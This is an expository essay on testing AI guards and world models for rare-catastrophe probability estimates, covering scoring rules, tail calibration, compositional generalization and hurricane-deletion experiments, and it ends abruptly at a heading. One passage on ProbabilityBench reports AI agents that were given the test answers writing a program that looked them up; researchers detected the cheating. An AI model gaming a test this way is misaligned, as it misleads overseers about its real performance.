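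Even when the true probabilities are known exactly, scores should be averaged over many worlds, because a lucky guess can score well in a single world. The average also shows how much of a model's error was avoidable. If m is the average true probability across all the worlds that look the same to the model, then the average of (p − q)² over those worlds is (p − m)² plus the variance of q. In the test with erosion switched off for training, half the worlds have q = 0.002 and half have q = 0, so m is 0.001. A model that answers 0.00024 has an average loss of about 0.0000016. Of that, 0.000001 is variance that no reasoner could have removed, and the remaining 0.0000006 comes from answering 0.00024 instead of 0.001.

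That average has to include the worlds without erosion. If every test world contains the held-out cause, a model that always assumes a hidden cause gets the best score, and we can't use the test to distinguish this habit from good judgment.

### Charging more for a missed catastrophe

A missed catastrophe usually does far more harm than a false alarm, and a dam's owner may want the score to reflect that. The obvious method, multiplying the loss by 1,000 whenever the catastrophe happens, would train a model to overstate the risk. With the Brier score, the expected loss is then smallest at p = 1,000q/(1,000q + 1 − q), which is about 0.67 when q is 0.002. The model would learn to report a two-in-three chance of losing the dam each year when the true chance is one in 500.

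The losses from each kind of mistake can go into the decision instead. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for both a probability and an action, and measures *regret*, the expected loss from the model's action minus that from the best action. Suppose that blocking a harmless action has a loss of 1 and allowing a catastrophe has a loss of 1,999. Blocking is then the better action whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 1/2,000, or 0.0005. If the true probability is 0.002, a guard that estimates 0.00024 allows the action and has a regret of 3, while a guard that estimates 0.001 or 0.05 blocks it and has no regret. In a world without erosion, where the action is safe, those last two guards would still block it and have a regret of 1.

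Regret at a single threshold is a crude measure, since it gives 0.001 and 0.05 the same score. But every proper score for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighted average of such regrets over many thresholds, and the scores differ only in the weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally, so it hardly penalizes an answer of zero when the right answer is 0.002. That error leads to a wrong decision only when the threshold lies between those two numbers, as 0.2% of thresholds do.

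Parulekar and Liu build their Shifted-Power Bregman loss on the same idea. It gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t + ε)^α. Ignoring the small shift ε, α = 0 gives squared error, α = 2 gives Itakura–Saito, and α = 1 comes close to the logarithmic score when probabilities are small. At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes answers equally if they are too high or too low by the same factor, and above 1.5 it penalizes the low ones more. So an owner can use α to state openly how much worse a missed catastrophe is than a false alarm, and the score stays proper.

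The shift keeps the loss finite when a model's answer is zero, and its size determines how large that loss is. With α at 2, a true probability of 0.002 and a shift of one in a million, the loss is about 2,000 for an answer of zero, compared with 16 for an answer of 0.0001. A smaller shift would make the loss for zero even larger. Because a single zero can decide the ranking, an owner should fix the shift before seeing the models' answers.

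In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, which method scored best depended on how the score weighted overestimates and underestimates. When it weighted them about equally, their splitting method beat the strongest existing method on one-layer and four-layer language models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

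A good probability doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Sun and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B to report more accurate probabilities. When they asked for probabilities and decisions separately, the decisions improved much less than the probabilities. Training on decisions alone improved the decisions but barely changed the probabilities. Their work has limited bearing on catastrophes, because the true probabilities in their diagnostic benchmark run from 0.02 to 0.98 and they rewarded probabilities by squared error. A test of a guard should still record both its probability and its decision.

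### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it, but judging forecasters only on disasters favours those who always predict one. Lerch and colleagues named their paper after this problem, the *forecaster's dilemma*.

They demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated cases, where each outcome is a number scattered around a centre. One forecaster knows the centre, another always forecasts the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" knows the centre but always adds 2.5 to it. Their mean squared errors over all cases are 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96, respectively. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the errors are 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the extremist has the lowest error. The effect fades when outcomes are highly predictable.

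*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem using the example of a shop that has sold out of strawberries by midday. If the managers check the sales forecasts only for days like that, even a well-calibrated forecaster will seem to have predicted too little. In the dam world, if the owner scores only the years in which the dam was lost, a probability of 1 will score best.

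Lerch and colleagues show that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome generally makes it improper, as happened with the factor of 1,000 above. Their remedy is to score every case on the forecast's probability of exceeding each level, giving more weight to the high levels whether or not the outcome reached them. Under one such score, the extremist's loss is 0.575, against 0.018 for the forecaster who knows the centre. In several of their simulations, however, the ordinary logarithmic score distinguished a correct forecast from a wrong one at least as well as the weighted scores did.

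Weights that depend on the true probability can cause similar trouble. Parulekar and Liu weight each event by a power of its true probability to stop common events from dominating an average. They point out that a forecaster who knows the probability has no reason to misstate it under this weighting. But when the cause is unseen, the model could be in any of several worlds with different rates. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a rate of 0.002 and the other with a rate of 0.0002. With α at 1, each world gets a weight of 1/q, and the best-scoring answer drops from 0.0011, the average of the two rates, to about 0.00036. The problem disappears when α is 2 and rarity gets no extra weight, because all the weights are then equal.

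### Tail calibration

The loss of the dam is a yes-or-no event, but many disasters vary in size, so a forecast has to cover the whole range. Proper scores have a further weakness at the extreme end of that range, called the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can score arbitrarily close to the true distribution. For example, a forecast could mix the true distribution of flood heights with one part in a million of a distribution with a much heavier tail. The expected score would hardly change, but for high enough floods, almost all of the forecast probability would come from the added part.

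This doesn't affect a single event with a fixed deadline, such as losing the dam within a year, because there is only one probability to score. For disasters that vary in size, *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking both occurrence and severity above a high threshold. For occurrence, the number of outcomes above the threshold should match the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. For severity, when an outcome exceeds the threshold, the size of the excess should follow the forecast distribution. A forecaster who doubles the correct probability of every flood above three metres would pass the severity check but fail the occurrence check.

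Allen and colleagues applied these checks to 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. The raw forecasts came from 51 runs of a weather model, so they gave zero probability to any amount of rain above the wettest run. A world model that estimates the probability of a disaster by counting how often it occurs in its own rollouts has the same problem. Two statistical corrections, based on different probability distributions, improved the forecasts. Choosing by overall score would have favored one of them by about 1%, even though its tails were too light and it was unreliable for heavy rain. The other was reliable both overall and for heavy rain.

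More flexible models don't necessarily solve this. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of model, from simple formulas to generative neural networks, on British wind speeds. None was calibrated for extreme winds. Penalizing miscalibrated tails during training improved calibration for extreme winds but made the forecasts for ordinary winds worse.

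These checks require counting extreme events, and a record without the held-out cause has none. In a simulator, the owner can produce them by running the test worlds for long enough. But a model can be well calibrated without using all the evidence. If half the worlds have erosion, a model that answers 0.001 for every world is perfectly calibrated, even if it missed clues that distinguish the worlds with erosion from those without it.

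### ProbabilityBench

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) scores language models against exact probabilities in three simulated worlds, which are about peer review, company defaults and an AI worker that may be leaking a secret. In each world, hidden factors determine the outcome by a fixed rule, and the model reads a memo that reveals only some of them. To get the exact probability, the researchers add up the probabilities of all the hidden states that would produce the same memo, then work out what share of that total comes from states that lead to the outcome.

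The leak is the easiest case to follow. The secret is one letter of the alphabet, and the worker writes 16-letter file names that other agents can see. Half the time, the worker puts the secret letter at a certain position in the name, and otherwise all the letters are random. If the memo gives the secret and the letter at that position matches it, the probability of a leak is 26/27, because a leak always produces a match and chance produces one in 26 times. If the memo only narrows the secret to a range of eight letters, and the letter at that position is in that range, the probability is 26/34. The memo never mentions the position, so the model has to work it out from examples.

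Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 solved examples each and scored their probabilities by KL divergence. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the other two worlds. More examples did not always help in a separate comparison of two models, where GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence on peer review rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50.

The researchers could also use the exact probabilities to detect cheating. They let some AI agents see the test answers while writing a prediction program. One agent's program for company defaults looked up the answers and got every case right. Its expected accuracy under the true probabilities was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that the best possible predictor would reach from the memos alone.

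The team also used the worlds to test common measures of calibration from samples. One measure sorts cases by group and probability bin, weights the gap between predicted and observed frequencies in each cell by the number of cases there, and reports the largest weighted gap. Even when the team scored the true probabilities, this measure reported an error at every sample size they tried, because the largest of many random gaps is never quite zero. The error shrank as the samples grew. A positive calibration error may therefore reflect only noise, and anyone who has the simulator can find out how much error noise produces by scoring the true probabilities on the same sample.

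Repeated outcomes can mislead in a similar way. If every case has a probability of 1/2 and the tester observes each one twice, a quarter of the cases will show a frequency of 0 and another quarter a frequency of 1. Dai and colleagues found that predictions can fit such frequencies well and still be far from the distribution of true probabilities. The distortion is worse for rare events. The true rate in the erosion worlds is 0.002 a year. If the owner of the dam world ran each one for 100 test years, about 82% would show no erosion, and the rest would show a rate of at least 0.01.

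ProbabilityBench can't yet test estimates of rare catastrophes, because the outcomes in its worlds happen between 21% and 50% of the time. Dai and colleagues also raise any answer below 0.001 to 0.001 before scoring, which keeps the divergence finite. If the true probability were 0.002, answers of 0.001, 0.00024 and zero would all receive the same penalty of 0.0004 nats. The benchmark also doesn't test unseen mechanisms, because the same rules generate the test cases and the solved examples. An owner could adapt the design by removing one rule from the worlds that supply the examples and setting the floor far below the smallest reference answer.

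## New combinations of known causes versus causes never seen

An owner can withhold a cause from training in several ways, and a model that handles one may fail on another. A model can predict a higher flood than any in its record by extending a rule it has already learned, but it could not predict erosion that way. The table lists five things an owner can leave out, with examples from the dam world or small additions to it.

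| What training lacks | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A value | The record gives rainfall in millimetres and stops at 150, but the test has 250 | Extend a known rule beyond the range in which it saw the rule work |
| A place | Erosion has destroyed other dams of the same design, but never this one | Apply a known rule somewhere new |
| A combination | Gates have jammed in wet years and operators have chained the gate shut in dry years, but nobody has chained it shut in a wet year | Put known rules together |
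| A rule over known variables | In the test world, heavy rain rushing through an open gate destroys the dam | Allow for an unseen rule that links familiar variables |
| A rule with an unseen variable | Erosion, which no column of the record describes | Allow for an unseen rule and an unseen variable |

Weather researchers have tested the second kind, by asking whether a model can transfer storms from one ocean basin to another.

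### A test of novelty

The owner can find out which kind of gap they have made by listing the rules that training teaches. Each entry gives an outcome, the variables that determine it, and the values of those variables for which the record shows the rule operating. The owner then splits the held-out pathway into causal links and looks for an entry for each one. The pathway is a new combination if every link has an entry, and it needs a new rule if any link has none.

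Suppose the request is to chain the gate shut, and heavy rain and a gate jam coincide in the model's record at their usual rate. In the years with both, the dam overtops and fails. If the record also shows that a chain shuts the gate, it contains every step: the chain shuts the gate, a shut gate in heavy rain causes overtopping, and overtopping destroys the dam. The model could then work out that chaining the gate raises the yearly probability of overtopping to 0.1, even though nobody in its record ever chained the gate in a wet year.

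The record in which rain and a jam never coincide is harder to classify. Both causes are familiar, so rain during a jam is a new combination. But no dam in that record ever overtops or fails, so the list has no entry for what causes overtopping or what overtopping does. A model given only yes-or-no columns therefore needs new rules over known variables. Even if the record included water levels and flows, the model would still have to learn from elsewhere, perhaps from other dams, that overtopping destroys a dam. The water would also be higher than in any training year, so an owner who withholds a combination may also be withholding a value outside the training range.

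The answer also depends on the learner's vocabulary, meaning the variables and rules it can represent. Erosion is not on the owner's list. But a learner that keeps a table of failure rates for each kind of year already has a cell for "dam lost in an ordinary year", and erosion only changes the number in that cell. This learner can give a rate, such as the 0.001 from Laplace's prior, without representing erosion.

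The learner can't identify which actions make erosion more likely. Suppose someone asks to raise the reservoir's water level, and higher water speeds up the seepage. The learner estimates the same rate of unexplained failure with and without the action, so the guard allows it. The owner should therefore draw up the list before the test, for a particular learner and record, and check whether the learner can represent both the disaster and the action's effect.

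### Video models in a simple physical world

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiments on these gaps in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained models to continue a video from its opening frames, using clips from a two-dimensional physics simulator. The models were trained from scratch, except for a ready-made component that compresses the images, so the researchers knew what the models had been trained on.

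In the simplest task, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The model sees three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest. Kang and colleagues measured the ball's velocity in the generated frames and compared it with the simulator's. A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes inside the training range. The measuring method alone produces an error of 0.010 on the simulator's own videos, so 0.012 is almost perfect. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427.

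Scaling did not help outside the range. A model with 90 million parameters had an error of 0.433 after 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better than one with 310 million.

Models handled unseen values better when training examples surrounded them closely. A model trained only on very slow and very fast balls tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball to match one of the two groups. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the groups, the model got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions between two balls, it handled unseen pairs of speeds well inside the region enclosed by the training pairs and badly outside it.

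Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitate the most similar training video rather than work out a general rule, which they call "case-based" generalization. To show this, they trained two models only on videos of fast balls. The first model's videos showed balls moving from left to right, and the second model's set also included mirror images of those videos. Given a slow ball moving right, the first model sped it up. The second sometimes made it reverse direction partway, which no ball does in either training set. The researchers suggest that a mirrored video had become the closest match.

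They also worked out which features decide the closest match. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball and a blue ball into a square. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so colour outweighed shape. Comparing the other features in pairs ranked colour as the strongest influence, followed by size, velocity and shape. If a dangerous object differed from harmless ones only in shape, a model like this would probably predict that it was harmless.

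### Seventy combinations of objects

The same models did much better on unseen combinations. Kang and colleagues used a simulator called PHYRE, in which objects fall, roll and collide. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and simulated 100,000 videos for each one used in training. People judged whether the models' videos broke the laws of physics.

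| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, combinations seen in training | Implausible videos, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The number of combinations and the number of videos grew together, so the experiment can't separate their effects on the fall from 67% to 10%, which is often taken as a reason for optimism about scale. Kang and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to variety. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced implausible videos 24% of the time. The novelty was mild because even the set of six included every pair of object kinds, so the models only had to handle new groups of four.

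One of the smaller experiments comes closer to a catastrophe pathway because it involves a chain of events. Half of the training videos showed two balls colliding away from any wall, and the other half showed a ball bouncing off a wall. When tested on two balls colliding near a wall, the model correctly generated the collision followed by the bounce.

These results measure accuracy, but estimating the probability of a disaster is more demanding. Suppose a world model is used to estimate a probability of 0.002 by counting disasters in its rollouts, and one rollout in ten breaks the laws of physics. There are then 50 faulty rollouts for every one that should contain the disaster, and the faulty ones may add disasters that would not happen or leave out ones that would.

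The simulator is also deterministic, so every test video has one correct ending, and nobody asked the models for a probability. Kang and colleagues found that a one-pixel difference could decide whether a ball fitted through a gap, and the models generated believable videos with the wrong result. In such cases, a forecaster with the same blurred view should assign some probability to each ending.

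### Later models

*Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulator and largely closed the gap outside the training range. Its model reduces each frame to the positions and extents of a few features. It calculates velocity and acceleration by subtraction across three frames, and a small network predicts only how the acceleration changes. Fixed arithmetic then adds these quantities to get the next position.

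Training used speeds from 1 to 4, while testing used speeds from 0.05 to 6 and included sizes outside the training range. When one model learned five kinds of motion together, its average position error was 0.050 inside the training range and 0.068 outside it. A standard video generator of the kind that Kang and colleagues used had errors of 0.086 inside and 0.592 outside. Most of the improvement came from the arithmetic. In tests with a separate model for each kind of motion, removing the arithmetic widened the gap between the two errors from 0.013 to 0.168.

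This explains Kang and colleagues' result more than it contradicts it. An ordinary video generator has to learn from examples that a ball keeps its speed, and may learn it only for the speeds it has seen. Li and colleagues built that rule into their model, so it can represent a speed of 6 without learning anything new. But they note that the same design, which records where features are and not what they look like, may be unable to represent a colour that changes over time. Such a model could miss a disaster that began with a warning light turning red. They also report only one run per model, on very simple scenes.

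Larger models with broad training have a different weakness. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prompted three pretrained video generators with specific physical settings, such as the strength of gravity or the bounciness of a ball, and measured the values in the resulting videos. In two of the three, the measured value depended on the seed, the number that fixes the random noise from which a generator starts, and hardly on the prompt. For example, a given seed produced roughly the same wrong gravity whatever the prompt asked for, and this wrong value changed with the seed.

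This result fits neither copying the nearest case nor returning to one default value. It also happened within the normal range of settings, so the generators failed to follow the request, not only to extrapolate. The test scenes were plain synthetic drawings, unlike most of the generators' training data, and many videos contained no measurable motion. Still, the result is a reason for caution when turning rollouts into probabilities. If 2% of seeds produce a disaster, that figure may reflect how the generator converts noise into motion, and it may stay the same when the danger changes.

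When a model must apply a long chain of known rules, it matters a great deal how the world is presented to it. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate videos of a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube going through nine prescribed moves. With 18 moves to choose from and no face turned twice in a row, about 46 billion sequences are possible. The models trained on at most 8 million videos, so nearly every test sequence was new, although every move was familiar.

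The best video model, with a billion parameters, got all the visible stickers right in 83.7% of the frames that followed a move. When Guo and colleagues gave the colours of the visible stickers directly to a network with 2.8 million parameters, one version was right 99.86% of the time after 20 moves. The rules of the cube were the same, so most of the difficulty came from tracking the cube through pictures.

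They also found that a model can have a low training loss and still fail on the chain. After 1.5 million videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower loss than one with 70 million parameters, but it got only 3.67% of frames right, compared with 41% for the smaller model. On a wider range of physics, *Apple-$\pi$* (2026) found that current video models generally do worse when several laws act in turn than when one law acts alone, because each law acts on the state produced by the one before.

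A model may also contain information that its videos don't show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of video generators to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. For the best generator, the classifiers were right about 81% of the time, while classifiers using the compressed images that went into it did no better than chance. So a tester might get a better estimate from a model's internal state than from counting outcomes in its rollouts. But the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of possible and impossible events, which an owner can't supply for a cause that has to stay hidden.

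*LikePhys* (2025) comes closer to testing probability estimates. It presents a video model with pairs of simulated clips that differ only in whether they obey physics, and checks which clip the model treats as more likely. Its 12 scenarios include collisions, cloth and flowing water. The test measures whether the model ranks the likelihood of two events correctly, so a model could pass every comparison and still give a disaster a probability a thousand times too small.

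### How a perfect predictor can ignore actions

In most of these experiments the model only observes, whereas a guard has to predict what an action will do. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal reason why a model that predicts the effects of actions needs to be tested on new combinations of states and actions.

Suppose the dam's operators always open the gate before heavy rain and leave it shut otherwise. A model can then predict every year in the record from the weather alone. Such a model makes the same prediction for heavy rain with the gate shut as with it open, because fitting the record never required it to use the gate's position.

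In general, let z be the state of the world, a an action, and T(z, a) the state that follows. If the training data come from operators who always take the action π(z) in state z, then the predictor h(z) = T(z, π(z)) makes no errors on those data, even though it ignores the action. Suppose two familiar actions, a and a′, lead to different results in the same state z. Since h(z) is a single value, it can't equal both T(z, a) and T(z, a′), so a test that tries both actions will reveal an error. More data from the same operators won't reveal it, because they always take π(z).

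A guard that relied on such a predictor would allow everything. The proof assumes the extreme case in which the operators never depart from their routine. If they depart from it once in a hundred times, a model that ignores the action is penalized, but only on those rare examples.

Nam and colleagues found signs of the same problem in trained models. They replaced the actions in the training data with others and measured how much the predictions changed. The predictions tended to change less in situations where the experts in the demonstrations nearly always took the same action.

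The benchmark turns four standard simulated tasks into eight new ones. Models train only on the original tasks. Three statistical checks confirm that each variable, such as the position of a block or the direction of a movement, takes familiar values in the new tasks, but that the combinations are rare in training. In one original task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and in a new version it has to move around the block without touching it. LeWorldModel, a model that plans from images, succeeded in 84.7% of attempts at the original task and 27.3% at the new one.

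The researchers then gave simpler models the true positions of the objects, to separate errors in seeing from errors in predicting. These models succeeded almost every time at moving around the block. Tasks that involved contact were still hard, so poor vision can't explain all the failures on them. One model succeeded in 74% of attempts to insert a peg into a slot but in only 16.7% of attempts to pull it out, which uses the same arm, peg and slot. Some models, however, did better on a new task than on the original.

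The statistical checks can't show that a task needs no new rule. In one of the new tasks, a gripper picks up a cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces. Every variable passes the checks, but Nam and colleagues describe the grip as a new kind of contact, and the forces on an edge may follow a rule that never appeared in training. Rain and a jammed gate would also pass, since each is common in the record.

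### When learning the parts is enough

Several theorems give conditions under which a model that has learned the parts must also be right about unseen combinations. The one in *AnyGoal* starts from the fact that each variable usually depends on only a few others. It has four conditions:

- The rules are the same in training and in the test, and the model sees the full state.
- The model has learned each rule correctly for the inputs that appeared in training, and can tell which regime applies, such as free movement or contact.
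- Each rule depends on a small, fixed set of inputs.
- In the test, each rule only receives combinations of *its own* inputs that it also received in training, in the same regime.

The whole state can then be new even though each rule receives only familiar inputs. If the error in rule k is at most ε<sub>k</sub>, the error in the predicted next state is at most the square root of the sum of the ε<sub>k</sub>². For example, if four rules are each off by at most 0.01, the predicted next state is off by at most 0.02. Nam and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a full theory, because training on expert demonstrations may not teach the rules correctly.

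The two dam records differ on the last condition. If rain and a jam coincide in the record, the overtopping rule has received both inputs together, so chaining the gate in a wet year gives it no new combination. If they never coincide, chaining the gate in a wet year gives the rule a pair of inputs it has never had, and the theorem does not apply. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) proves a similar condition for models that compose concepts. A new combination is safe if, for each hidden variable, the range of its direct causes lies within the range covered by some single seen combination.

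Other theorems cover rules that receive new inputs, but they restrict the form of the rule. Nam and colleagues point to work by Dong and Ma, Lachapelle and colleagues, and others on additive functions, which add together a separate contribution from each input. Three cases are enough to determine a fourth. Suppose a reservoir does not rise in a dry year with the gate open, rises by 2 metres in a wet year with the gate open, and rises by 3 metres in a dry year with the gate jammed. If the effects add up, it rises by 5 metres in a wet year with the gate jammed. The dam then overtops if its crest is 4 metres above the normal level.

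With only yes-or-no entries, the same assumption gives the opposite answer. None of the three observed kinds of year has any overtopping, so the predicted probability for rain with a jam is also zero. Overtopping needs both causes at once, and an additive rule leaves out that interaction. The conclusion of a theorem like this is reliable only if its assumption about the form of the rule is correct, and a record with no overtopping can't confirm that assumption. Nam and colleagues note that generalization may still be possible when causes interact, but only with further assumptions about how they interact.

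Related results concern recognition. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) considers images that combine two concepts, such as colour and shape, each with the same number of possible values. If a model's internal features are the sum of one part for each concept, the model can recognise every combination after seeing each value in only two. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations would be enough for it to recognise the other 80. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that recognising new combinations also requires features of this kind, with the parts for different concepts at right angles to each other. However, a model that recognises heavy rain and a jammed gate in the same picture cannot necessarily predict their combined effect on the dam.

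None of these theorems bounds the error in a small probability. The probability of a pathway is the product of the probabilities of its links, each given the ones before it, so errors multiply. If a model underestimates the probability of each of three links by a factor of two, it underestimates the probability of the disaster by a factor of eight. The estimate also depends on how often the causes coincide. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.05 gives the right probability for rain with a jam only because the two are independent, and if someone has deleted every coincidence from the record, they will seem dependent.

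### A game with separate rules

Testing such predictions requires a world whose rules can be changed one at a time. In *Multiverse Mechanica*, Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2026) built one as a turn-based fantasy combat game. Its rules cover shields, weapon range, immunity to elements such as fire and ice, and several kinds of spell. Each rule has its own section of the code and a graph of its causes and effects.

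The shield rule has three links. A warrior with a light weapon may carry a shield, a warrior with a shield may block an attack, and a successful block prevents damage. The game can play the same scene twice with the same random seed and change only one thing, such as whether the warrior has a shield. Any difference between the two videos then comes from that change. In the dam world, an owner could likewise run the same weather twice, once with the gate free and once with it chained, and count the dams destroyed only when the gate was chained. Erosion would destroy the same dams in both runs, so it would not add noise to the comparison.

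Ness and colleagues further trained an image generator on pairs of scenes so that it would change only what the rule affects. They traced both pictures in a pair back to the random noise the generator would have produced them from, and penalised any difference in that noise. The average difference fell from 0.79 to 0.09. But the generator's pictures of the changed scene became less like the game's own, and a standard similarity score fell from 0.36 to 0.20. The experiment covered single frames, not whole videos.

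All the rules appeared in training, so the experiment does not show how a model would treat an unseen one. The separate code would make that easy to test, since an owner could switch the shield rule off and on again, as with erosion. The owner would also need to ask a stricter question than Ness and colleagues do. They say only that each link's outcome has a probability above zero, so a model in which shields block one attack in a million would fit their description as well as one in which shields block half.

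## Weather models trained without the strongest storms

The best deletion experiment on a real system concerns tropical cyclones, which are called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest of these storms from a weather model's training data and then tested whether it could forecast storms stronger than any that remained. A "gray swan" is weather that is physically possible but so rare that the record has no example.

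The model is FourCastNet, a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to several days. FourCastNet learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model.

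### Five training sets

Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, which falls as the storm gets stronger. For the main deletion, they removed every snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), a quarter of the training data. In ERA5, that threshold roughly separates Categories 1 and 2 of the five-step hurricane scale from Categories 3 to 5.

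A network might do worse simply because it had less data. To check this, the researchers built a control set of the same size and mix of seasons by removing snapshots at random but keeping all the strong storms. In two more sets, they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin.

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Capture the intensification, but tend to be too weak |
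| Random control | A quarter of the snapshots, none with a strong tropical storm | About as good as with the full set |
| No strong tropical storms | Every snapshot with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Stay near the 988 hPa limit |
| None in the Western Pacific | Snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa in that basin | Intensify in that basin, but less than with the full set |
| None in the North Atlantic | Snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa in that basin | Intensify in that basin, but less than with the full set |

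The researchers trained five networks on each set, starting from different random weights. They tested all 25 on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, and they treat these storms as Category 5. Each network started from 51 slightly different versions of the initial weather, so the five networks trained on each set produced 255 forecasts of a storm from a given starting time.

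### Forecasts that stopped at the edge of the record

In 2023, the winds of Hurricane Lee rose by 140 km/h in one day. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full set or the random control reached Category 5 pressure, but about a day late. The networks trained without strong tropical storms predicted that Lee would first weaken, and in none of their forecasts did the pressure fall below 980 hPa within five days. In ERA5, it dropped to about 960 hPa, according to an article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues in *SIAM News*.

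The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, these networks predicted that the storm would strengthen for about a day and then almost stop strengthening. When a forecast started a day after the storm reached 988 hPa, they predicted that it would weaken towards the pressures in their training data.

This did not show up in the usual measures of accuracy. The same networks forecast global weather, cyclone paths and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms about as well as the others did. Their forecasts of Category 5 storms also looked like ordinary forecasts of weaker storms.

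Sun and colleagues scored pressure and did not ask for a probability, but the share of forecasts that reach Category 5 could serve as a crude estimate. That share was zero for Lee. A few forecasts across all 20 storms reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. Counting these forecasts would give a probability above zero for a reason unrelated to storms.

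The way the researchers removed storms from the training data may explain part of the error. The last stage of training uses predictions two steps ahead, so they also removed the two snapshots before each one that crossed the limit. A storm at 990 hPa therefore stays in the data only if it does not fall below 988 hPa in the next 12 hours. A network that learned these data perfectly would predict that storms stop strengthening near 988 hPa, much as a good reasoner would underestimate erosion if the dam's owner had secretly deleted the records from years with erosion. This does not explain the errors in forecasts that started below 988 hPa, because the training data had no tropical storms that strong. The networks had to extrapolate from weaker storms, and they failed.

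### Why storms in another ocean helped

The networks' training data still included low pressures. The researchers had left in storms outside the tropics, where pressure often falls below 988 hPa, but these storms did not help.

Sun and colleagues think this is because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses in rising moist air, and its winds are strongest near the centre. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses. In the tropics, very low pressure nearly always comes with very strong wind, but in the middle latitudes it often comes with light wind. The network predicts from the whole state of the atmosphere, so training on similar pressures helps little when the winds, temperatures and humidity that come with them are different.

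Tropical cyclones in the Atlantic and the Pacific work in much the same way. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Networks trained without strong Atlantic storms also predicted intensification in the Atlantic. This surprised the researchers because the inputs implicitly include location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

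These networks still trained on many strong storms. The Western Pacific accounts for about 51% of the storms removed in the main deletion, and the North Atlantic for about 9%. Sun and colleagues suggest that having fewer strong storms to learn from may explain why the forecasts were worse than with the full data.

They also checked whether the networks had learned a basic physical rule of tropical cyclones. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances the outward effects of the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

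g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here g is gravitational acceleration, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around the centre, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 obey this balance. The forecast storms violated it within about 200 km of the centre, about as badly in networks trained on the full data as in networks trained without strong storms.

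So the missing balance cannot be the main reason one group failed, and forcing the networks to respect it might not help. It also means the networks trained on the full data could predict how a Category 5 storm would strengthen without having learned the rule that links its wind to its pressure. A tester who holds no storms out of the training data can easily mistake this success for knowledge of the mechanism.

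The same physical laws govern Category 2 and Category 5 storms, so the experiment did not test whether a network can allow for a rule it has never seen. The main deletion withheld a range of storm strengths, and the single-basin deletions withheld a place. If a network cannot extend a rule to stronger storms, there is little reason to expect it to allow for an unseen rule. Sun and colleagues also studied only one model and one kind of extreme weather, mainly because of the cost of training. They expect similar models to have the same weakness, but call this speculation.

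### Rainfall in Dubai

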